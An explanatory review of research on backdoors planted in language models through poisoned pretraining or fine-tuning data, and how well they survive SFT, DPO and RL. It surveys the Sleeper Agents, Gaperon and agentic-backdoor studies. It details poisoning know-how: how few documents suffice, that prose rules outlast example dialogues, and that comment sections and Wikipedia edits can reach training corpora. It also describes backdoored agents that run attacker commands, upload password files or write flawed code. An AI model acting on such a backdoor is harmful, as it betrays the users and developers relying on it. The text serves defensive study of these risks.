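# Why Backdoors Learned in Pretraining Can Survive Safety Training

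## Backdoors, training stages and what purification means

In machine learning, a backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in its input. Attackers usually create a backdoor by poisoning the training data, which means adding examples that pair the trigger with the hidden behaviour. A model with a backdoor can do well on every ordinary test, because those tests do not contain the trigger. Language models are particularly at risk because they get most of their training from web text that no one has read through. They are trained to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests only after that. A backdoor learned in the first stage can survive clean training in the later stages, and researchers can only partly explain why.

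Godey and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, planted a harmless backdoor in their English-French language models so that others could study it. The models have 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters and were trained on two to four trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers scattered 25,600 documents through the training data, each used once, in which ordinary English leads to a phrase of three Latin words and then French. When they tested the phrase on 1,000 web documents that the models had not seen, the 8-billion-parameter model switched to French 98.9% of the time.

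Unexpected French output is harmless and easy to measure. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* that one can compare the scores the model gives to French and English words, whereas a precise measure of harmful output is much harder to design. They also tried the three Latin words in other orders. Four of the five rearrangements still worked at least 96% of the time, and only the full reversal dropped to about 70%. So the model had learned to respond to more than the exact phrase in the poisoned documents. What it learned is called the backdoor feature, meaning whatever in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and activations (the values it computes for a given input) detects the trigger and links it to the hidden behaviour.

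### The training stages and who controls their data

Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The model reads a very large body of text and learns to predict each next token. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a recent case in full, because the Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data along with the models. These models train on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on another 100 billion tokens of selected material with an emphasis on mathematics, code and question answering, and then on long documents. Everything after that is post-training, which turns the pretrained model into an assistant or an agent (a model that acts by running commands or using tools).

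No single party controls a pretraining corpus. Site owners decide whether strangers can post on their pages, crawl operators decide which pages to copy, and developers decide what to filter out. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a planted reader comment would reach the training data. They simulated the process on stored web pages and posted nothing live. About 3.4% of the pages had a comment system, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages that got that far passed the filters. Together, these rates give about 0.13% of pages. That is probably an overestimate, because the 3.4% counts every page with a comment system, even if strangers can't post there. Even so, it is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in the corpus behind Olmo 3, which is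 0.067%.

The poisoning rate is the share of training data, usually counted in tokens, that an attacker supplied. It can mislead when corpora differ in size, because the same number of poisoned documents is a smaller share of a larger corpus. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used 250 poisoned documents of about 1,680 tokens each, or about 420,000 tokens in all. That is 0.0035% of the training data for their 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for their 13-billion-parameter model.

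Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then uses pairs of responses, a better and a worse one for the same prompt. It raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse, while a penalty keeps the model close to the version it started from. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own outputs and receives rewards for them, often from a program that checks whether a calculation or piece of code is correct. The rewards depend only on what the model does, so RL neither rewards nor penalizes a hidden behaviour that never appears during this stage.

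The stages differ greatly in size. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) build a small command-line agent with 4 billion parameters from scratch and list the resources each stage used. The processor-hours below are the number of graphics processors multiplied by the running time.

| Stage | Training material | Amount | Processor-hours | Who controls the data |
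| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | Web text | About 100 billion tokens | About 1,730 | Site owners, anyone who can post, crawl operators, the developer |
| SFT | Example responses | About 144,000 examples | About 62 | The developer, often with public datasets or contractors |
| DPO | Pairs of responses | 9,369 pairs | About 3 | The developer and whoever ranks the responses |
| RL | Tasks with a checkable result | 200 tasks | About 36 | The developer, who picks the tasks and the scoring |

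Commercial and open post-training are both far larger than this. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the Olmo 3 recipe, reports 2.1 million examples for SFT and 150,000 pairs for DPO. Some of that material comes from outside the developer's own staff. About 302,000 of the SFT examples are from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with a chatbot, and Souly and colleagues note that outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data too. Post-training in an experiment is "clean" because the researchers have made it clean. A real developer has much more control over post-training data than over the web, but that control is not complete.

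### Purification

Purification is any change to a trained model's weights that is meant to remove a backdoor. *Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from detection, which flags a suspicious model or input but does not change the model.

The simplest way to purify a model is to keep training it on clean data and hope that the hidden behaviour fades. Some versions also train the suspect model to match the answers and internal activations of a clean teacher model. Pruning instead deletes neurons that stay inactive on all ordinary inputs, on the guess that they might respond to the trigger. The defender then repairs the damage with a little fine-tuning. Fine-Pruning, a 2018 method, works this way. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), it can weaken backdoors substantially while mostly preserving accuracy on clean inputs.

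Other defenders try to find the trigger first. Neural Cleanse (2019) uses optimization to search for input patterns that could be acting as triggers, then uses them to repair the model. In later methods, the defender adds the reconstructed pattern to ordinary inputs, pairs them with correct answers and retrains the model. A defender who had the real trigger could skip the reconstruction and fine-tune on inputs containing that trigger, paired with correct answers. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) calls this exact purification. Almost no defender could do it in practice, but it provides a benchmark for the other methods.

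Weight editing rewrites particular associations directly, with little retraining. ROME, one such method, can undo a backdoor if the defender supplies the triggered behaviour and the behaviour that should replace it. This again requires a good deal of knowledge, and it relies on the backdoor being in one place. Chen and colleagues try to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger. They train pairs of models from the same starting point, one on poisoned data and one on clean, and subtract one set of weights from the other. From many such differences they build a typical "backdoor direction", then shrink the parts of a suspect model's weights that line up with it. They also describe other defences that work on a model's internal representations, for instance by finding disturbances there that produce unsafe output and training the model to resist them.

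Ordinary safety training was not designed to belong to any of these groups. It resembles further training on clean data, and people often expect it to remove backdoors too, but its examples are meant to teach refusals and politeness. They aren't chosen with a trigger in mind, and unless they happen to contain the trigger, they don't correct how the model responds to it. Hu and colleagues warn developers not to assume that post-training will remove the effects of poisoned data in the corpus.

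### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the hidden behaviour. It should be reported with the false-trigger rate, the share of inputs without the trigger on which the behaviour appears anyway. A model that switched to French on 95% of all inputs would have a high ASR but no backdoor, because the switch wouldn't depend on the trigger. Souly and colleagues report the false-trigger side as two accuracies: how often the model behaves normally with no trigger, and how often it does so with a phrase that looks like the trigger, which is the harder test. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, poisoned agents gave the attacker's command on at most 0.06% of attempts at trigger-free tasks, and models without poison never gave it.

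Measuring the attack success rate (ASR) also requires a judge, human or automated, to decide which attempts succeeded. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how the judge's errors affect the result. If the true success rate is α, and the judge recognises a share t of real successes but wrongly counts a share f of failures as successes, the expected ASR is tα + f(1 − α). With f at 2%, a model that never misbehaves still has an expected ASR of 2%. These errors matter little when the backdoor makes the model switch language, which is easy to recognise, but they matter more when the judge has to decide whether an answer was harmful.

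A bigger source of confusion is the number of attempts. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. Pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt. Pass@32 counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts succeeds. Suppose a model has a constant 8% chance of success on each attempt. The chance that all 32 attempts fail is 0.92^32, or about 7%, so the chance of at least one success is about 93%. One researcher could correctly report 8% using pass@1, and another 93% using pass@32, for the same model.

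If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to criticize a published comparison of two methods for getting around a model's refusals, in which one method had 392 attempts per prompt and the other had one. With 392 attempts, a method with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

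The formula assumes that every prompt is equally easy, but real prompts vary in difficulty. Hu and colleagues report both measures for their 4-billion-parameter agents after RL, averaged over three training runs. With a trigger that occurs naturally in users' requests, Pass@32 was 92.7% and Pass@1 was 50.9%. With a rare string that an attacker has to insert, the figures were 10.5% and 1.8%. If every prompt had a 1.8% chance of success, Pass@32 would have been about 44%. Instead, the successes were concentrated on some prompts. Where the rare string worked at all, it worked in about 17% of attempts (1.8 divided by 10.5), and on the other prompts it failed all 32 times. Converting one measure into the other therefore requires knowing how the chance of success varies across prompts.

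Hu and colleagues prefer Pass@32 because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is a fair reason to use it for measuring how much danger remains. Pass@1 is a better measure of how much later training has weakened a backdoor, because the attack's chance of success per attempt can fall from 50% to 25% on every prompt while Pass@32 barely changes.

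### Removal and suppression

Suppose a developer trains the language-switching model further, and it now continues in English after the Latin phrase. This could be removal, meaning that the training destroyed the backdoor feature and nothing in the weights connects the phrase with French any more. It could also be suppression, meaning that the feature is still there and still responds to the phrase, but something the model learned later keeps it from affecting the output. ASR is calculated from outputs, which are the same in both cases, so a developer cannot tell from an ASR of zero which one has happened.

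Min and colleagues found that two purified models can have similar attack success rates (ASRs) even when the backdoor is much easier to restore in one of them. They trained image classifiers to give a wrong answer whenever a small patch appeared in the picture, and then purified them. A classifier that had never seen any poison gave the attacker's answer on 0.57% of triggered pictures, through ordinary mistakes. The rate was 0.94% after exact purification and 0.78% after feature shift tuning, a method that fine-tunes on clean data only. Feature shift tuning had the lower ASR, but brief retraining on a few triggered pictures brought its backdoor back and left the exactly purified model almost unchanged. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) measures how much of the original backdoor is still present inside a model, and reports residues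 in models that had already gone through a defence.

Both works study image models, where "pretraining" can mean something different from what it means for language models. Min and colleagues use "the pretraining phase" to mean a classifier's initial training on poisoned pictures. In their main experiments, this was 100 passes through CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images. For two other image sets, they started with a network that already had clean training on a large image collection and introduced the poison during ten passes of fine-tuning. In a language model, that would count as planting the backdoor after pretraining. Poison made up between 1% and 10% of the pictures, compared with 0.1% or less of the tokens in the corpus of Hu and colleagues. Such classifiers are good evidence that purification can suppress a backdoor without removing it, but weaker evidence about a backdoor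 that a language model picked up from a few documents among billions.

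## Models poisoned during pretraining and then trained on clean data

The most direct way to test whether a backdoor lasts is to pretrain a model from scratch on a poisoned corpus, give it clean post-training, and then try the trigger. Few researchers have done all of this because pretraining is expensive. Earlier studies mostly planted the backdoor in a model that had already finished pretraining, as Hubinger and colleagues did in *Sleeper Agents* (2024).

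In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to run the full experiment, from poisoned pretraining through clean post-training. They pretrained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% (100 million) were poisoned. They then trained the models on clean data, using SFT on helpful conversations and on safe replies to harmful requests, followed by DPO on the same material. They did this for four hidden behaviours, each in its own set of models.

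| Hidden behaviour | Needs a trigger? | What the researchers measured | Result after SFT and DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Share of replies that another language model rates as very improbable text | Up to 100% of replies |
| Repeating the prompt | Yes | Share of the prompt's tokens that reappear in the reply | Above 1 billion parameters, more leakage than a hand-written request gets from clean models |
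| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | Share of replies that a safety classifier marks as unsafe | No consistent difference from clean models |
| Favouring one side of a comparison | No | Which of two answers the model rates as likelier | Consistent bias towards the poisoned side |

Zhang and colleagues count three of the four attacks as persistent. One of those three, the biased comparisons, isn't a backdoor because it needs no trigger, so anyone who asks the question gets the biased answer. Of the three attacks that are backdoors, two persisted.

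"Persistent" here means only that the poisoned models still differed measurably from clean ones after SFT and DPO. For most of these attacks, we can't tell how much of the effect post-training removed, because there is no good measurement from before it. The poisoned documents imitated conversations, and a model fresh from pretraining doesn't hold conversations well enough to score, so Zhang and colleagues give only sample outputs for those models.

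The gibberish backdoor gave the clearest result. The researchers scored each reply by its perplexity, which is roughly one divided by the probability that a separate language model gives to the average token, and counted any reply above 100 as gibberish. Without the trigger, poisoned and clean models were indistinguishable on this measure. SFT and DPO had trained the poisoned models to write coherently many thousands of times, but never with the trigger in the prompt.

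The attack also required little poisoned data. Zhang and colleagues retrained their models at poisoning rates of 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001%. The results at 0.01% resembled those at 0.1%, and the effect was still clear at 0.001%, or one million poisoned tokens in 100 billion.

### The backdoor that did not last

The jailbreak backdoor was meant to make a model comply with any harmful request followed by the trigger. On a standard set of harmful requests, the poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers than the clean ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ordinary safety training overwrote the backdoor, and they contrast this with *Sleeper Agents*, where it did not.

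That explanation may be right, but the data also fit others. The trigger still strongly affected the models, whose replies often broke down into incoherent text that the classifier did not count as unsafe. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may have been too weak to answer a harmful request coherently because they had trained on only about 5% of the full corpus. If so, a more capable model with the same poison might have complied.

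Souly and colleagues also point out that a model fresh from pretraining hasn't learned to refuse, so it tends to continue a harmful request with harmful text whether or not the trigger is there. A jailbreak backdoor becomes visible only after safety training has taught the model to refuse, and by then it may be gone. This kind of test therefore can't distinguish a backdoor that safety training erased from one that pretraining never produced, which makes it weaker evidence that safety training removes backdoors than it first appears.

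### How little poison it takes, and how slowly the effect fades

Zhang and colleagues measured poison as a share of the corpus. Souly and colleagues tested whether the share matters, or only the number of poisoned documents. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each corpus included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which paired a trigger with gibberish. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained 72 models in total, using three random seeds for each setting (a seed fixes the random choices in a training run).

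The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents. With 250 or 500, the trigger raised the perplexity of the text by more than 200 at every model size, and a rise of 50 is already noticeable. With 100, the attack failed. The larger models were trained on more clean text, but this did not protect them.

The figure of 250 documents from Souly and colleagues measures how easily a model learns a backdoor. They took their measurements on models straight out of pretraining, with no SFT, DPO or RL, and they state that they did not assess whether such backdoors survive realistic post-training.

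Souly and colleagues tested persistence in a separate set of experiments on Pythia 6.9B, an open model whose developers published its intermediate versions. They took the version from halfway through pretraining and continued training it on data with poison mixed in, until a trigger made it switch from English to German almost every time. They then trained it on clean pretraining data for at least 1,700 more weight updates, and the attack success rate fell slowly.

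How quickly the backdoor faded during clean training depended on how Souly and colleagues had mixed the poison into the pretraining data. They tried three mixtures, all of which had reached nearly 100% attack success before clean training began. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. A short test therefore can't capture a backdoor's durability in a single measurement, because the ranking can change if the test runs longer. Souly and colleagues decline to say what causes the differences, which seems wise given that they tested only three mixtures.

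In another run, Pythia trained on five fully poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, then on clean data for the remaining 1,000 or so steps. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. As an illustration, if the first 100 clean steps lowered it by ten percentage points, lowering it by twenty would take about 10,000 steps. The early drop therefore makes clean training look more effective than it turns out to be.

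Right after the poisoning, the model also switched to German for some phrases that only resembled the trigger. Clean training soon corrected those mistakes, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly, so for a while clean training made the backdoor more precise. A defender who tested phrases close to the trigger, but not the trigger itself, would have seen rapid improvement.

Training aimed at the hidden behaviour worked much better. As a stand-in for safety training, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 questions in German with answers in English. German represented harmful output, which the examples taught the model not to produce. The ASR was close to zero after 250 steps, whether or not the model had first gone through ordinary instruction training on 52,000 examples. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model in which they had planted the backdoor through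 fine-tuning, 100 such examples brought the ASR below 30%. Enough general clean data can have a similar effect on a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. When they poisoned the start of fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the ASR nearly to zero.

These results may help explain the pattern in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Their safety data taught models to refuse harmful requests, which is the opposite of what the jailbreak backdoor was for, and only that backdoor failed. Nothing in their post-training dealt specifically with gibberish or with repeating prompts, and those backdoors lasted. Three backdoors are too few to establish a rule, and the rule would be of limited use because a developer has to guess the hidden behaviour before training against it. An ASR near zero, in Pythia or any other model, could mean that training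 either removed the backdoor or suppressed it.

### An agent tested after every stage

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues included RL and measured one backdoor from pretraining through to the finished product. Neither of these earlier studies included RL or could measure a backdoor all the way through. Hu and colleagues used the architecture of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models to train models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on the same 100 billion tokens of web text with 0.1% poison. They then trained each model on clean data with SFT, DPO and RL to make it a command-line agent. The hidden behaviour was to issue a fixed command that would run an attacker's program on the user's machine.

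Each model was tested after every stage on about 1,000 requests that did not resemble the poisoned documents, with 32 attempts at each request. An attempt counted as a success if the output contained the complete command. An automated judge checked a sample of the successes and rated at least 93.7% as commands that would have worked. Each cell in the table gives Pass@32 and then Pass@1, averaged over three seeds. The "natural" trigger is a family of file paths, and the "rare" trigger is the string that an attacker has to insert.

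| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural | 0.6 billion | 8.0% / 0.3% | 14.2% / 0.7% | 15.4% / 0.8% | 13.1% / 0.7% |
| Natural | 1.7 billion | 2.9% / 0.1% | 55.9% / 14.1% | 56.0% / 13.6% | 51.9% / 10.9% |
| Natural | 4 billion | 30.2% / 3.8% | 92.0% / 48.7% | 91.3% / 48.3% | 92.7% / 50.9% |
| Rare | 0.6 billion | 0.4% / 0.0% | 3.1% / 0.2% | 3.9% / 0.3% | 2.1% / 0.1% |
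| Rare | 1.7 billion | 1.1% / 0.0% | 6.8% / 0.8% | 6.9% / 0.8% | 4.0% / 0.4% |
| Rare | 4 billion | 0.4% / 0.0% | 13.1% / 2.2% | 13.8% / 2.3% | 10.5% / 1.8% |

The attack success rates in the table start low after pretraining and rise at SFT, the first clean stage, in one case from 2.9% to 55.9%. This is surprising because the rates should start high and fall if clean training wears backdoors away. Hu and colleagues attribute the rise to the format of the test. A model fresh from pretraining has not been trained on the chat format that the agent uses, and it also scores about zero on ordinary command-line requests in that format. SFT teaches the format, which enables the model to carry out both ordinary requests and the attacker's command.

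Unpoisoned models went through the same stages, including SFT, and never gave the attacker's command, even when the trigger was present. In the poisoned models, the connection between trigger and command must therefore have been in the weights at the end of pretraining, although a test at that point would mostly have missed it. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter model with the natural trigger. It averaged 30.2% straight after pretraining, almost entirely because one seed scored 85.0%, while the other two scored under 5%.

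DPO changed almost nothing, but the training was mild. The pairs covered safe and unsafe replies in conversation, not command-line work, and the learning rate (which sets the size of each change to the weights) was a fortieth of the rate in SFT. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a longer or more relevant DPO stage would do.

RL trained the models on command-line tasks, and some signs suggest this weakened the backdoor. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's single-attempt rate fell by about a fifth with the natural trigger and by half with the rare one. The 4-billion-parameter model's rate also fell by about a fifth with the rare trigger but rose slightly with the natural one. None of these changes is large compared with the differences between seeds. With the natural trigger, the three 1.7-billion-parameter runs ended with Pass@32 rates from 24.4% to 83.5%.

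Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After RL, they wrote the correct command for 11.5% of standard requests, compared with 11.9% for the clean model. Hu and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorized the file paths in the poisoned documents. After SFT, the 4-billion-parameter models responded to 92.2% of requests containing paths from those documents and 92.0% of requests containing new paths of the same kind. They had learned something broader than the examples, as had the language-switching models that accepted the trigger's words in a different order.

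### Model size and the amount of poison

At a 0.1% poisoning rate, the larger models ended with stronger backdoors. With the natural trigger, the difference is hard to attribute to chance, because the weakest 4-billion-parameter run ended at 87.9% on Pass@32, above the best run at either smaller size. Hu and colleagues hypothesize that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training.

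The trend with model size is less secure in other experiments. Hu and colleagues also trained some models with 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, matching the amount of text to the size of the model. After RL, Pass@32 was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The middle figure is also odd because it is five times the average for the same size of model at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, even though its own rate was only 0.025%. Each of these settings had a single run, so chance could explain a lot, but the results still make it risky to conclude from the main results that the effect changes smoothly with model size.

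The earlier experiments also show no simple effect of model size. Souly and colleagues found that models of every size learned to produce gibberish about equally well from a fixed number of poisoned documents. In Zhang and colleagues' models, the prompt-repeating backdoor got stronger with size, but the other attacks showed no clear pattern. Larger models may learn a backdoor better when the hidden behaviour takes some skill. Any model can write gibberish, but only a fairly good one can copy a long prompt or produce an exact command in the middle of an unrelated task.

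The backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents was much weaker after RL when they used less poison. They lowered the poisoning rate for the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare trigger, again with one run for each setting. Pass@32 after RL was 20.0% at a rate of 0.1% with the seed they used, 0.8% at 0.01%, and 1.4% at 0.0005%, which is 2,500 documents. Hu and colleagues attribute the increase between the two lowest rates to noise. At the lowest rate, about 14 of the 1,000 requests produced the command at least once, and 0.07% of all attempts did. The same requests never produced it without the trigger, so a weak backdoor remained.

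Hu and colleagues trained five models, across all three sizes, with 250 poisoned documents each. None gave the command in any attempt after SFT, DPO or RL, so the backdoor had either been removed or never formed. This doesn't contradict the finding that 250 documents are enough, because Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that produces gibberish and measured it before any post-training. But the figure can't be assumed to hold for other behaviours or for finished assistants.

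### Rules in prose and example dialogues

All the figures so far for Hu and colleagues' agents come from poisoned documents that state a rule in ordinary prose, as if describing how some system is meant to behave. Hu and colleagues also tried poisoned documents containing example dialogues, in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. The dialogues worked far less well. In the 4-billion-parameter models with the natural trigger, average Pass@32 was 0.0% after pretraining, 3.3% after SFT, 3.8% after DPO and 3.2% after RL. With the rare trigger, the average never went above 0.2% for any model size at any stage.

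Hu and colleagues propose that example dialogues teach the model a pattern of response, while prose teaches it something more like a belief about which command to run in a given situation. On this account, clean post-training easily replaces the pattern with better ones because it contains many dialogues. It also shows the model how to use its tools but never corrects the belief, so the agent keeps acting on it in a format that did not appear in the poisoned documents.

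The researchers offer this conjecture as one possible explanation. To support it, they cite earlier work in which models trained on documents that merely state a fact went on to act as if it were true. But they counted commands and did not measure beliefs. They also don't show that clean training overwrote anything. The dialogue backdoor could first be observed after SFT, when it was already weak, and it stayed about equally weak. SFT may have erased a strong pattern, or the pattern may never have been strong.

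A more ordinary explanation is that the chat formats differed. The example dialogues used various public chat formats, but not the one the finished agent uses, so the models may have linked the behaviour to formats that never appeared again. This could not happen with prose, which has no chat format. Zhang and colleagues' results count somewhat against this explanation, because their gibberish backdoor survived even though their poison also consisted of dialogues in the wrong formats. However, producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour. Testing the dialogue-poisoned models in the formats of their own poison, before and after SFT, would help to decide between the two explanations.

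### What the experiments leave out

The largest model to go through both poisoned pretraining and a full course of clean post-training had 7 billion parameters, and the largest whose post-training included RL had 4 billion. Commercial models are far larger. Hu and colleagues expect them to be at least as vulnerable, because the effect showed no sign of levelling off in the sizes they tested. That concern is reasonable, but the trend is too unsteady outside their main setting to support a prediction.

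The hidden behaviours were also simple. A model can produce gibberish, a change of language or a fixed command in nearly the same way every time. A more worrying backdoor would have to adapt, for example by adding a security flaw suited to whatever program the agent was editing. Hu and colleagues say they don't know whether pretraining could plant such a behaviour as durably.

These experiments omit mid-training, a phase that many developers now put between pretraining and post-training. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens of selected material, as much text as Hu and colleagues used for all of pretraining. In Pythia, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, so a long mid-training phase might do more against one than the SFT, DPO and RL in these experiments. The mid-training data might also contain poison. Nobody has tested the effect of mid-training on a backdoor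 like this one.

### Outside the laboratory

Zhang and colleagues argue that their poisoning rate of 0.1% is realistic because an attacker could exceed it by editing Wikipedia alone. Earlier work had estimated that an attacker could alter about 6.5% of English Wikipedia just before the site makes the regular copies that developers download. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the corpus that Zhang and colleagues used, so those edits could poison about 0.27% of it. The argument is weaker for the corpus behind Olmo 3, where Wikipedia accounts for 0.067% of documents, and 6.5% of that is about 0.004%. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the first is a share of the data and the second is a share of documents, but Wikipedia edits could clearly poison a smaller part of the Olmo 3 corpus.

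Graf and colleagues object to the reliance on Wikipedia because it is so unlike the rest of the web and because earlier studies ignored how filtering affects poisoned text. They estimate that planted comments could reach up to about 0.13% of pages. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 0.1% in the experiments, because a comment is usually a small part of a page, so the share of tokens would be much lower. But in a corpus of a billion pages, 0.13% would be 1.3 million documents, and Hu and colleagues still detected a faint backdoor with 2,500. There is still no test of whether a model learns as much from a comment at the bottom of someone else's page as from a document written entirely as poison.

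Developers can also get closer to real conditions by planting a harmless backdoor in a model that people will actually use. Zhang and colleagues recommend this, and at least two open projects have done it. The language-switching models described in *Gaperon* have a German trigger as well as the French one. The UK AI Security Institute supplied the documents that taught the models both triggers, with the same number for each. Both triggers work in all three model sizes, from about 90% of the time in the smallest to 99% in the largest. The German trigger works almost as often as the French one, even though German makes up less than 1% of the training text. The developers released the models and the training data publicly.

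*Gaperon* presents these rates as a sign that backdoors can persist throughout training on trillions of tokens. The rates are impressive evidence of learning, since each poisoned document appeared only once, but poor evidence of persistence, because the documents were spread over the whole of pretraining and the models kept training on new ones. The project's own post-training, which consisted of SFT alone and included examples meant to teach refusals, would be a better test. However, the published trigger rates are for the pretrained models, and Kulumba and colleagues also used a pretrained version to study how the French trigger works internally. Whether the triggers survived SFT is therefore an open question, though it should be easy to answer because the fine-tuned models are public too. The answer would be informative because the developers found that SFT on English examples alone gave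 the best results overall, and such examples train a model to answer English with English, the behavior that the backdoor prevents.

*Apertus* (2025), on another open family of models, describes a test of whether a behaviour learned in pretraining would last through realistic post-training that never reinforced it. The developers added a small number of invented conversations to the pretraining data only, in which a user asks something in English, adds a trigger and gets a reply in German. They kept the number very low to avoid side effects, and perhaps too low. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) mention preliminary tests in which the released models did not respond reliably to the trigger. They put the number at 50 conversations, repeated twice, and think this is the likely reason for the failure. One hundred documents were also too few in Souly and colleagues' gibberish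 experiments. The failure therefore probably reflects how little the models learned in the first place, and isn't good evidence that post-training removed anything.

Researchers planted every backdoor described here and knew its trigger when they tested for it. Their experiments can't show whether anyone has maliciously planted one in a commercial model. Developers could easily miss such a backdoor because they wouldn't know which trigger to try.

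## Backdoors planted after pretraining and followed through later training

Most experiments on lasting backdoors start with a model that someone else has pretrained. Researchers fine-tune it on examples that pair a trigger with a hidden behaviour, train it further on clean data, and then test whether the trigger still works. This avoids the cost of pretraining and lets researchers study bigger models, including one with 30 billion parameters and a commercial model from Anthropic.

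Researchers can also choose how strong the backdoor is at the start by changing the number of poisoned examples, and a small change can have a large effect. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned customer-service agents on about 4,000 examples of completed tasks, some of them poisoned. The trigger never worked with 40 poisoned examples, worked about 1% of the time with 80, and worked 97% of the time with 100.

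The set-up is also realistic, because many developers build on other companies' models. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give the example of Composer 2, which the coding company Cursor built from the open model Kimi K2.5. If the supplier of such a model had planted a backdoor, only the developer's own training could remove it before the model reached users.

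These experiments are a less certain guide to backdoors from pretraining. An attacker who poisons a pretraining corpus contributes a tiny share of it, usually in a format that the finished assistant never uses. A researcher who plants a backdoor by fine-tuning uses a much higher concentration of poisoned examples, all in the assistant's own format. The two kinds of backdoor may be stored differently in the weights, and one could be easier to remove than the other. One advantage over the pretraining experiments is that the ASR is meaningful from the start, so any loss during SFT is easy to see.

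### Sleeper Agents

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write code with security flaws when a trigger was present, then tried to train the behaviour away. Backdoors could persist through SFT, RL and adversarial training, according to the summary of the results in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026).

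The RL was standard safety training, in which a separate model scored each answer for being helpful, honest and harmless, and the training made high-scoring answers more likely. According to Zhan and colleagues, the backdoored models still wrote flawed code afterwards, and in one set-up slightly more often than before. Hubinger and colleagues thought the increase could be noise or a result of a general improvement in the model's abilities.

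Adversarial training goes further than ordinary safety training because the developer searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and trains it to behave well on them. In *Sleeper Agents*, this may have taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely instead of removing the behaviour. This could happen if the search finds inputs that set off the behaviour by mistake but never finds the real trigger, since training would then correct only the mistakes. Souly and colleagues saw something similar when they trained Pythia on ordinary clean text.

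*Sleeper Agents* showed that safety training could fail to remove a backdoor. It didn't establish how often this happens, and later experiments have produced very different results.

### Coding agents after SFT and RL

Zhan and colleagues followed one backdoor through the training that a developer might give a coding agent. They used three open Qwen models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The trigger was a comment in the code, and the hidden behaviour was to upload a file of passwords and keys to an attacker's server. They planted the backdoor with 2,345 pairs of examples, in which the agent misbehaved when the comment was present and worked normally when it was not.

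The clean training began with SFT, which consisted of 3,000 weight updates on 5,000 examples of successful coding work. RL then used 1,600 tasks, with full reward for solving the problem and partial reward for a change that resembled the correct one. The researchers kept the tasks for planting, testing and SFT separate, so that the attacker in the experiment had no access to the developer's data. They measured the ASR on 100 unfinished pieces of work that contained the trigger, with one attempt at each. The trigger appeared at a random point in the work in the main test, and as early as possible in another, when the agent had done little or nothing.

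| Parameters | Random point: after planting | Random point: after SFT | Random point: after RL | Early trigger: after SFT | Early trigger: after RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |

SFT caused most of the weakening of the backdoor in every model, and RL changed very little. The agents did not upload the file in any of the 100 matching cases without the trigger, so the remaining behavior was still a backdoor, though a much less reliable one.

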